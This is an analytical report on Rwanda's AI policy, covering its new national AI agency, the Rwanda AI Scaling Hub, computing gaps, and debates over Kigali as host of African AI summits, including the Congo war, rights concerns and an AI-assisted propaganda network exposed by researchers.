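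C4IR Rwanda will continue alongside the agency. Ingabire described the centre as a platform for developing policy, testing regulation and bringing institutions together, while the agency will concentrate on putting AI into use. Their work may overlap, because the 2023 plan also gave C4IR Rwanda practical tasks, some shared with the ministry, including data-sharing schemes, a yearly index of AI readiness and the prototypes for the five national projects. The two bodies will need to agree on who does these now.

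The agency's duties can also conflict, because it is supposed to attract investment and speed up adoption while being responsible for ethics and safety. If it is judged on how many systems it gets into use, it has a reason to scrutinize them less. RURA, which wrote the national guidelines on AI ethics, could act as a check if it keeps its separate role.

On the agency's legal basis, Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet approved establishment of National Artificial Intelligence Agency* lists one event, the Cabinet decision, and classes it as an act of the executive. Nkurunziza reported that, as of June, the government had not published the agency's structure or timetable. The Cabinet decision was nevertheless enough for hiring to begin, and on 27 October Kagame appointed three senior officials to run operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica. Olivier Twagirayezu,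 the new head of operations, had directed the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, the country's main AI funding programme, since 2025. He had earlier spent five years at Smart Africa, the alliance behind the Africa AI Council.

The headline of *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) calls Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution. This is wrong on any ordinary meaning of "institution", because Ethiopia and Nigeria have had state AI centres since 2020, and the OECD lists a Centre for AI Research among South Africa's initiatives. *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (Njoya, 2026) makes the safer claim that the agency is the first such institution in Rwanda.

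### The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub

The Scaling Hub is the clearest example of funding that followed the April 2025 summit. The Gates Foundation and the ICT ministry signed an agreement there to set up the hub, with $7.5 million from the foundation and an initial focus on health, farming and education. The foundation planned similar centres in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal within a year, according to CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. The centres are meant to help promising AI tools get past the pilot stage, where many development projects end.

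Njoya reported that by June 2026 the Rwandan hub had secured about 25 billion Rwandan francs, or $17 million, from several partners. If that total includes the original $7.5 million, more than half the money came later. The hub's funding is tiny compared with the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but its funders are named and it has projects to spend the money on.

The projects include digital health tools, forecasts of demand for medical supplies, AI-assisted diagnosis in maternal care, and software that assesses pupils' learning. The New Times describes what these tools are for but gives no figures for users, costs or effects on patients and pupils. The programme began in 2025, so it may not have such results yet. The hub exists to find out which tools deserve wider use. To judge that, it would be more useful to know whether clinics run out of medicine less often or fewer dangerous pregnancies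 go unnoticed than to count the tools launched.

The government's targets go far beyond the hub. In March 2025 it announced plans for 50 AI applications across several sectors, and Ingabire has spoken of AI contributing up to 6 per cent of GDP, according to Hanyurwimfura. The contribution to GDP, unlike the number of applications, will be hard to measure because most of it would come from small improvements inside other industries.

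### Kigali Innovation City and computing

Kigali Innovation City is a planned technology district for universities, companies and digital infrastructure. In 2019 its promoters described a $2 billion public-private development that would create more than 50,000 jobs, according to JBHE. CMU-Africa opened its building there the same year, with Volkswagen and Mara Phone close by. Hanyurwimfura still describes the district as under development in 2026, along with a National Data Centre, but cites a 2022 government document. Neither source gives a completion date.

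Kigali may already have some of the data centre capacity it needs for ordinary government work. According to a caption in Nkurunziza's article, the new agency will rely on an unnamed "established data centre". But a data centre that stores records and runs websites may be no use for training AI models, which takes many specialised processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) and a lot of electricity.

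The National AI Policy aimed to give Rwandan companies and researchers cheaper access to computing, partly through foreign cloud services, and to make Rwanda a host for cloud infrastructure serving the whole continent. For the second aim, the plan lists a feasibility study, land for data centres, better internet connections and a roadmap for a "hyperscale" centre, the very large type that big cloud companies use. The indicator of success is a blueprint, so Rwanda could meet it in full without installing any processors. The summary does not give the eventual centre's capacity in megawatts.

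The most concrete computing project announced at the Kigali summit was the AI Factory, a data centre with Nvidia processors that the African technology company Cassava Technologies planned for other countries. CIPESA reported that the first site would open in South Africa in June 2025, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. These are some of Africa's largest economies and have far more potential customers than Rwanda. Rwandan developers could still rent processors at those sites, which may well be cheaper than building a small centre at home. However, they would rely on another country's infrastructure, and the declaration called for sovereign computing for each region rather than each state.

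Rwanda does not appear to have gained comparable capacity since then. In August 2026 Esther Kunda, a director general at the ICT ministry, told The New Times that access to high-performance computing was one of the biggest constraints on small AI companies (allAfrica). She said the new agency would arrange shared computing so that no company had to bear the full cost alone. In June, Ingabire had said only that the agency would "potentially" offer shared infrastructure. Kunda sounded more definite but gave no size, site or opening date.

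Local companies want more than processors. In the same article, Samuel Mizero, whose start-up UMVA AI gives young programmers access to AI coding tools, asked for help with high electricity costs. UMVA AI already runs servers where Rwandans can store data locally, but it needs more funding to expand its model. Jean Marc Ntirushwa, the founder of Circuit Notion, called for data centres inside the country. His company's language model, Incuti AI, digitises handwritten text for people who read only Kinyarwanda, and it needs paper records. Some public and private institutions have put his requests on hold, saying the documents are confidential. A new data centre would not get him those records, but the agency might if it can persuade ministries to release documents that are safe to share.

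## Objections to Kigali as host, and the replies

Critics of Kigali as a host are mainly concerned about Rwanda's part in the war in neighbouring Congo, repression at home and who gets heard at the summits. They rarely mention the city's shortage of processors. Some also question how central Kigali is to African AI policy.

Most of the criticism over the war and repression is about Rwanda in general and would apply equally to other international events held there. The Rwanda chapter of Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) records complaints of "sportswashing", or using sport to improve a government's reputation, when Kigali hosted the world road cycling championships in September 2025, but nothing comparable about AI conferences. Criticism of the AI summit itself comes mainly from Chinasa Okolo, who attended it, and from CIPESA, a digital policy organisation for East and Southern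 Africa.

### The war in eastern Congo

The summit opened at a bad time, on 3 April 2025. In January and February the M23 armed group had captured Goma and Bukavu, two provincial capitals in eastern Congo. Military sources cited by Human Rights Watch said several hundred Rwandan soldiers led the advance on Goma. The United States imposed sanctions on a Rwandan minister of state in February, and the European Union sanctioned Rwandan officials and a gold company in March. On 17 March Rwanda broke off relations with Belgium and expelled its diplomats. The Belgian government's *Belgium reacts to Rwanda's disproportionate decision to cut diplomatic ties* (2025) blamed the decision on Rwanda's unwillingness to talk.

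Britain's response bears most directly on conferences. On 25 February it paused some aid, limited trade promotion and said it would "cease high-level attendance at events hosted by the Government of Rwanda". Rwanda called the measures punitive and argued that they would do little to help Congo or bring about a political solution (Njeru 2025, *Rwanda condemns UK for sanctions, aid suspension*).

Okolo noticed that prominent funders of African AI, particularly European and North American development agencies, were missing from Kigali that April. Few AU employees came either, apart from the chairperson of the AU Commission and the commissioner for infrastructure and energy. Okolo linked both absences to the conflict, but presented this as a personal observation.

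The British measures make the inference plausible, since Rwanda's ICT ministry was one of the summit's hosts. But they covered only senior British attendance, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of delegates by employer. Washington was also cutting USAID at the time, which gave American agencies another reason to stay away. The evidence on the AU is weaker still, because its most senior official attended and the AU signed the declaration.

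By August, British and Canadian aid bodies were back in Kigali for their roundtable alongside the Indaba, which researchers organise. Donors may therefore have been avoiding the Rwandan government's events more than the city. If so, the conflict is a bigger problem for summits than for research conferences.

African governments were less deterred. Thirteen South African soldiers died in eastern Congo in January 2025 while serving in a regional force that backed the Congolese army, and Kagame quarrelled publicly with South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa (Hervada, 2025, *Rwanda Classified*). South Africa still signed the Africa Declaration less than three months later. Congo did not sign, which leaves a real gap in a continental agreement.

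The war in eastern Congo has not ended. Kagame and the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, signed a peace accord in Washington on 4 December 2025, but M23 still held Goma and Bukavu at the end of October 2026, according to The Observer's *US sanctions Rwanda over M23 rebels support* (2026). The accord calls for monthly security meetings, but the last publicly confirmed one was in September, according to allAfrica's *Un an après sa ratification, où en est l'accord de paix* (2026). In June, Congo took Rwanda to the International Court of Justice.

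The United States has imposed five rounds of sanctions to pressure the parties. In March 2026 it sanctioned the Rwandan army and four senior officials. On 28 October it sanctioned the defence ministry and Zigama, a savings society it accuses of handling payments for weapons. A UN Security Council committee added leaders of M23's political movement and an allied militia to its own sanctions list in July, according to allAfrica's *AFC/M23 Official Says UN, U.S. Sanctions Undermine Peace Efforts* (2026).

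Rwanda denies backing armed groups in Congo and points to the threat from the FDLR, a militia in eastern Congo with origins among the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. Rwanda's foreign minister has said that Kigali is unfairly blamed while Congo fails to keep its side of the peace accord (allAfrica's *U.S. Shows 'Increasingly Blatant' Bias Over DR Congo Peace Deal* (2026)). The FDLR is dangerous, and UN investigators have documented its executions and abductions. But Rwanda's denial that it supports M23 is hard to believe, because UN experts found evidence that Rwandan troops fought alongside M23 and directed it (ABC News' *US imposes sanctions on Rwandan defense ministry* (2026)). The accord makes both problems harder to solve because Rwanda's withdrawal and Congo's action against the FDLR each depend on progress with the other.

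The October sanctions do not make it illegal to attend a conference in Kigali. They bar Americans from most dealings with the defence ministry and Zigama, but no organiser of AI meetings appears to be under sanctions. An American sponsor could pay for a stand, though its lawyers would probably want to check who would receive the money. Reputation is the larger risk. Bayern Munich dropped its "Visit Rwanda" advertising in August 2025 under pressure from fans and rights groups, and Arsenal ended its eight-year partnership that November.

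The best reply to the objection is that most governments and many businesses keep coming anyway. On 13 October 2026, two weeks before the latest sanctions, Kagame announced that Formula 1 would hold a grand prix in Rwanda early in the next decade. Rwanda has also made itself useful to other states. Augé (2026), in *Les vecteurs et moyens de l'influence extérieure grandissante du Rwanda*, points to its peacekeepers in the Central African Republic and its troops in northern Mozambique, who protect gas projects run by some of the world's largest energy companies. These ties answer the practical worry that a Kigali summit would be empty, but they don't answer the moral objection, and they offer little reassurance about Western public money, which the Africa AI Fund will probably need. Britain made lifting its measures conditional on significant progress towards peace and a Rwandan withdrawal,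 and that condition still looks unmet, so a second summit could easily see the same absences as the first.

### Rights and AI-written propaganda

The Africa Declaration promises to respect privacy and human dignity, but Rwanda's own record on both is poor. *Freedom on the Net 2025*, a report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and civil liberties, gives Rwanda 34 out of 100 for internet freedom, down from 36 a year earlier, and zero out of four on self-censorship.

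Part of the fall came from prison sentences for online speech. In October 2024 a court sentenced one YouTube user to seven years on charges that included genocide denial and spreading false information. The rest came from new rules on SIM cards. Users must now pass a biometric check to register one, and phone companies must keep the registration data for ten years. This makes it much harder to use a phone anonymously and creates the kind of sensitive database that a declaration on responsible AI should address.

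Monitors have recorded more cases since. In June 2025 police arrested the opposition leader Victoire Ingabire (not the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire) in connection with a trial of members of her party. Aimable Karasira, an academic who had talked on YouTube about relatives killed by Hutu extremists and by the party that now governs, had been in detention since 2021 and died in May 2026, on the day set for release. Civicus Monitor's *Authorities continue crackdown on digital commentators as imprisoned YouTube-based critic dies mysteriously* (2026) calls the circumstances highly questionable. The same month, prosecutors accused two journalists of "publishing rumors" after they reported on an unofficial detention centre in Kigali.

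The government disputes much of this picture and has denied allegations that it used Pegasus spyware to track critics and that it organised attacks on exiles. When the UN Human Rights Council completed its latest review of Rwanda on 30 June 2026, the government accepted 87 per cent of the recommendations. This is a high share, but accepting a recommendation means little until someone checks whether the government has carried it out. Laws against genocide denial are also easier to justify in Rwanda than almost anywhere else, given the role of hate broadcasts in 1994, but they don't justify detaining people who report on a detention centre.

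The most relevant case for an AI conference is a network of X accounts that used AI to flood discussions of Rwanda with messages favouring Kagame and the ruling party. Researchers at Clemson University described the network in June 2024 in *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren 2024). They had been watching the response to "Rwanda Classified", a set of investigations by the journalism network Forbidden Stories into the death of a Rwandan journalist and the silencing of critics.

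The researchers identified at least 464 accounts, which had posted more than 650,000 messages since that January. Older propaganda networks tend to be detectable because they copy the same text. This one used ChatGPT to reword each message many times, so the researchers had to look for other signs. Posts had the same structure across accounts, usually a sentence or two followed by a hashtag, and different accounts published them almost simultaneously. Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024) describes posts in which the operators had mistakenly left their instructions to ChatGPT, or its reply offering fifty ideas for thanking the ruling party. Activity was highest during working hours and fell at weekends, which suggests that people were posting as part of their jobs.

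About 52 per cent of the content dealt with the war in Congo and 16 per cent attacked Kagame's critics, according to VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024). Most of the rest praised him. In the days after Forbidden Stories published its investigations, the 464 accounts produced 44 per cent of posts with the hashtag #RwandaClassified.

VOA reported the 650,000 messages as posts made with AI, but that figure is the network's whole output since January, and it is unclear how many of them AI wrote. Because the researchers relied partly on errors and repetition, they would probably have missed a more careful operation. It is also unclear who was in charge. VOA attributed the campaign to Kagame's government, but the working-hours pattern shows only that someone probably employed the people posting. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed up Clemson's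 lead and banned a set of accounts, but its *Rwandan election content* (2024) linked the activity only to "individuals in Rwanda". Neither investigation tied the network to C4IR Rwanda or the ICT ministry.

The network does not seem to have persuaded many people, since OpenAI found no post with more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But persuasion may not have been the aim. Morgan Wack, one of the Clemson researchers, thought the #RwandaClassified posts were meant to discredit the investigation and bury it under other material, which a network can do even if nobody reads its posts. Wack warned on allAfrica (2024) that later campaigns would be harder to detect.

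The OpenAI bans did not stop the campaign. In February 2025, as fighting spread in Congo, Hervada found that accounts from the original list were still posting. One published 40 posts in 11 minutes calling for sanctions on Congo, and another shared AI-generated pictures of Ramaphosa on a heap of minerals. After Rwanda broke with Belgium that March, weeks before the Africa Declaration, accounts using similar methods began to harass Belgian officials, according to Freedom House.

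The declaration gives other governments no way to raise these concerns with Rwanda, so a government can sign its passages on privacy and dignity without changing anything at home. The declaration would have the same weakness if it had been signed in Accra or Nairobi, and many other signatories have poor records too. A rule that only free countries may host would also exclude Addis Ababa, where the AU has its headquarters. These points are a good defence of holding continental meetings in Rwanda, but a weaker defence of basing a permanent AI body there, because Ghana and Kenya both give journalists and opposition parties more freedom.

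Repression can also change what people say at a conference. Rwanda lets in almost everyone, but in May 2024 immigration officers at Kigali airport turned back a senior Human Rights Watch researcher who had meetings with diplomats. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to the Universal Periodic Review of Rwanda* (2025) reports four such refusals since 2008. Rwandans abroad have more to fear. Freedom House has documented physical attacks and other actions by the Rwandan government against its nationals in at least seven countries since 2014.

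No similar case involving an AI meeting seems to have come to light. A talk on crop forecasting or speech recognition is unlikely to cause trouble, but one on spyware, facial recognition or political propaganda is more likely to. A good test for the next summit would be whether a Rwandan researcher could present the Clemson findings there and go home safely.

### Participation and hype

Civil society groups had milder complaints about the summit itself. After it ended, CIPESA circulated a joint statement it had drafted with Mozilla, Pollicy (an African feminist technology group) and several others. They addressed it to African leaders and the summit's organisers, and demanded decent AI jobs for Africans, meaningful public participation in AI governance, and resources for inclusive AI development. The statement had 25 signatories when CIPESA invited others to sign.

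The statement applauds the summit's discussions and calls for including people who are left out of decision-making. It does not object to Kigali or Rwanda, so anyone who cites it against the host is misusing it. Its weakness is that its three demands are broad, and it gives no way to tell when a government has met them.

The demand for public participation still looks largely unmet. The Africa AI Council has eight members from outside government, but none represents a trade union or a human rights organisation. The new AI Leaders Collective could include such people if Smart Africa chooses them. The declaration promises to train more AI practitioners, but that is only part of what the signatories wanted on jobs. Many Africans will encounter AI at work as data labellers, content moderators or clerks, and their pay and conditions need separate attention.

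Okolo's sharper criticism concerns "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve problems that are really social or political. At a session sponsored by Google, the data company Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, delegates received a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. Companies that sell AI have an interest in governments believing this.

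Okolo also heard one speaker predict artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, by the end of 2025. Another wanted to build a large language model for every African language. Okolo thought the prediction had no support and the plan was infeasible because many languages have so little text, and suggested smaller models that run on cheap phones. AI has advanced very quickly since Okolo wrote in August 2025, so judgements from that time about what it cannot do may no longer hold. The objection to "the Only Way" does not depend on them, because even a very capable model is of little use to a clinic without electricity and cannot make a corrupt official honest.

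Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda, one of the organisers, told the summit that AI could unlock $2.9 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. CIPESA reported that speakers at an independent webinar the day before had criticised the $2.9 trillion forecast because governments had neither made AI policy inclusively nor trained a workforce for AI. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The $2.9 trillion is about the size of Africa's entire annual output and comes to more than $260,000 for each person lifted out of poverty. Either nearly all of the gain would go to people who are not poor, or the figures come from separate estimates that should not be presented together.

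But the summit did address the obstacles. CIPESA noted that speakers repeatedly raised the shortage of computing power: Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 per cent of its AI specialists can get the computing they need for complex work. Delegates also discussed skills and energy. Side sessions covered regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Rwanda also unveiled a centre that uses AI to help run emergency medical services.

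Some businesses and investors did take part, including Google, Sand Technologies, Cassava Technologies and the Gates Foundation. Most of the people whose absence Okolo noted were from public development agencies, which matter because they often pay for things with no quick commercial return, such as datasets in small languages.

Both critics gave the summit credit. CIPESA listed the declaration, the scaling hubs and the endorsement of the Council among the important steps taken in Kigali. Okolo called the summit a significant milestone and wrote that, for many observers, it was the first major international forum to represent African perspectives comprehensively. Okolo also thought the electricity, internet access and education that AI requires would be worth having even if AI investment collapsed. That is probably the best defence of the declaration's more ambitious promises, if governments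 spend the money on those things first.

### One hub or several

The hype would have been much the same in any host city, and several others now compete for the role. Nairobi has the strongest financial case because the African Development Bank backs the $10 billion initiative from its AI forum. Nairobi also produced its own declaration in May 2026, and Kenya's economy is much larger than Rwanda's.

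Addis Ababa has more formal authority because it is the seat of the African Union. Accra's claim is weaker because the Pan African AI Summit is an event without a permanent policy body to support it.

Smart Africa's secretariat is in Kigali, and its staff support the Africa AI Council between meetings. In July 2026, President Paul Kagame also became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which shares its name with the ITU's AI programme. The ITU already helps to steer Smart Africa, so the appointment builds on an existing relationship. It also gives Rwanda a voice in discussions well beyond Africa, which neither a conference in Accra nor a fund in Nairobi provides by itself.

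The chairmanship of Smart Africa belongs to Kagame, not to Kigali. Augé argues that Rwanda's international role depends mainly on the president, who made 48 foreign trips in 2019, 27 of them within Africa. Smart Africa has its own staff and can continue after his chairmanship ends, but it is unclear whether a successor could persuade as many heads of state to take part.

Rwanda has also benefited from weak competition. According to Augé, South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria have been less active abroad because of trouble at home, while Rwanda has built a network of 50 embassies with an economy of under $15 billion. Morocco is the only other African state that has been expanding its diplomacy in a similar way, and its economy is about ten times as large. If a bigger country made AI diplomacy a priority, it could offer a far larger market and more computing power than Rwanda, but it would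 find it harder to replace the working relationships that Smart Africa has built since 2013.
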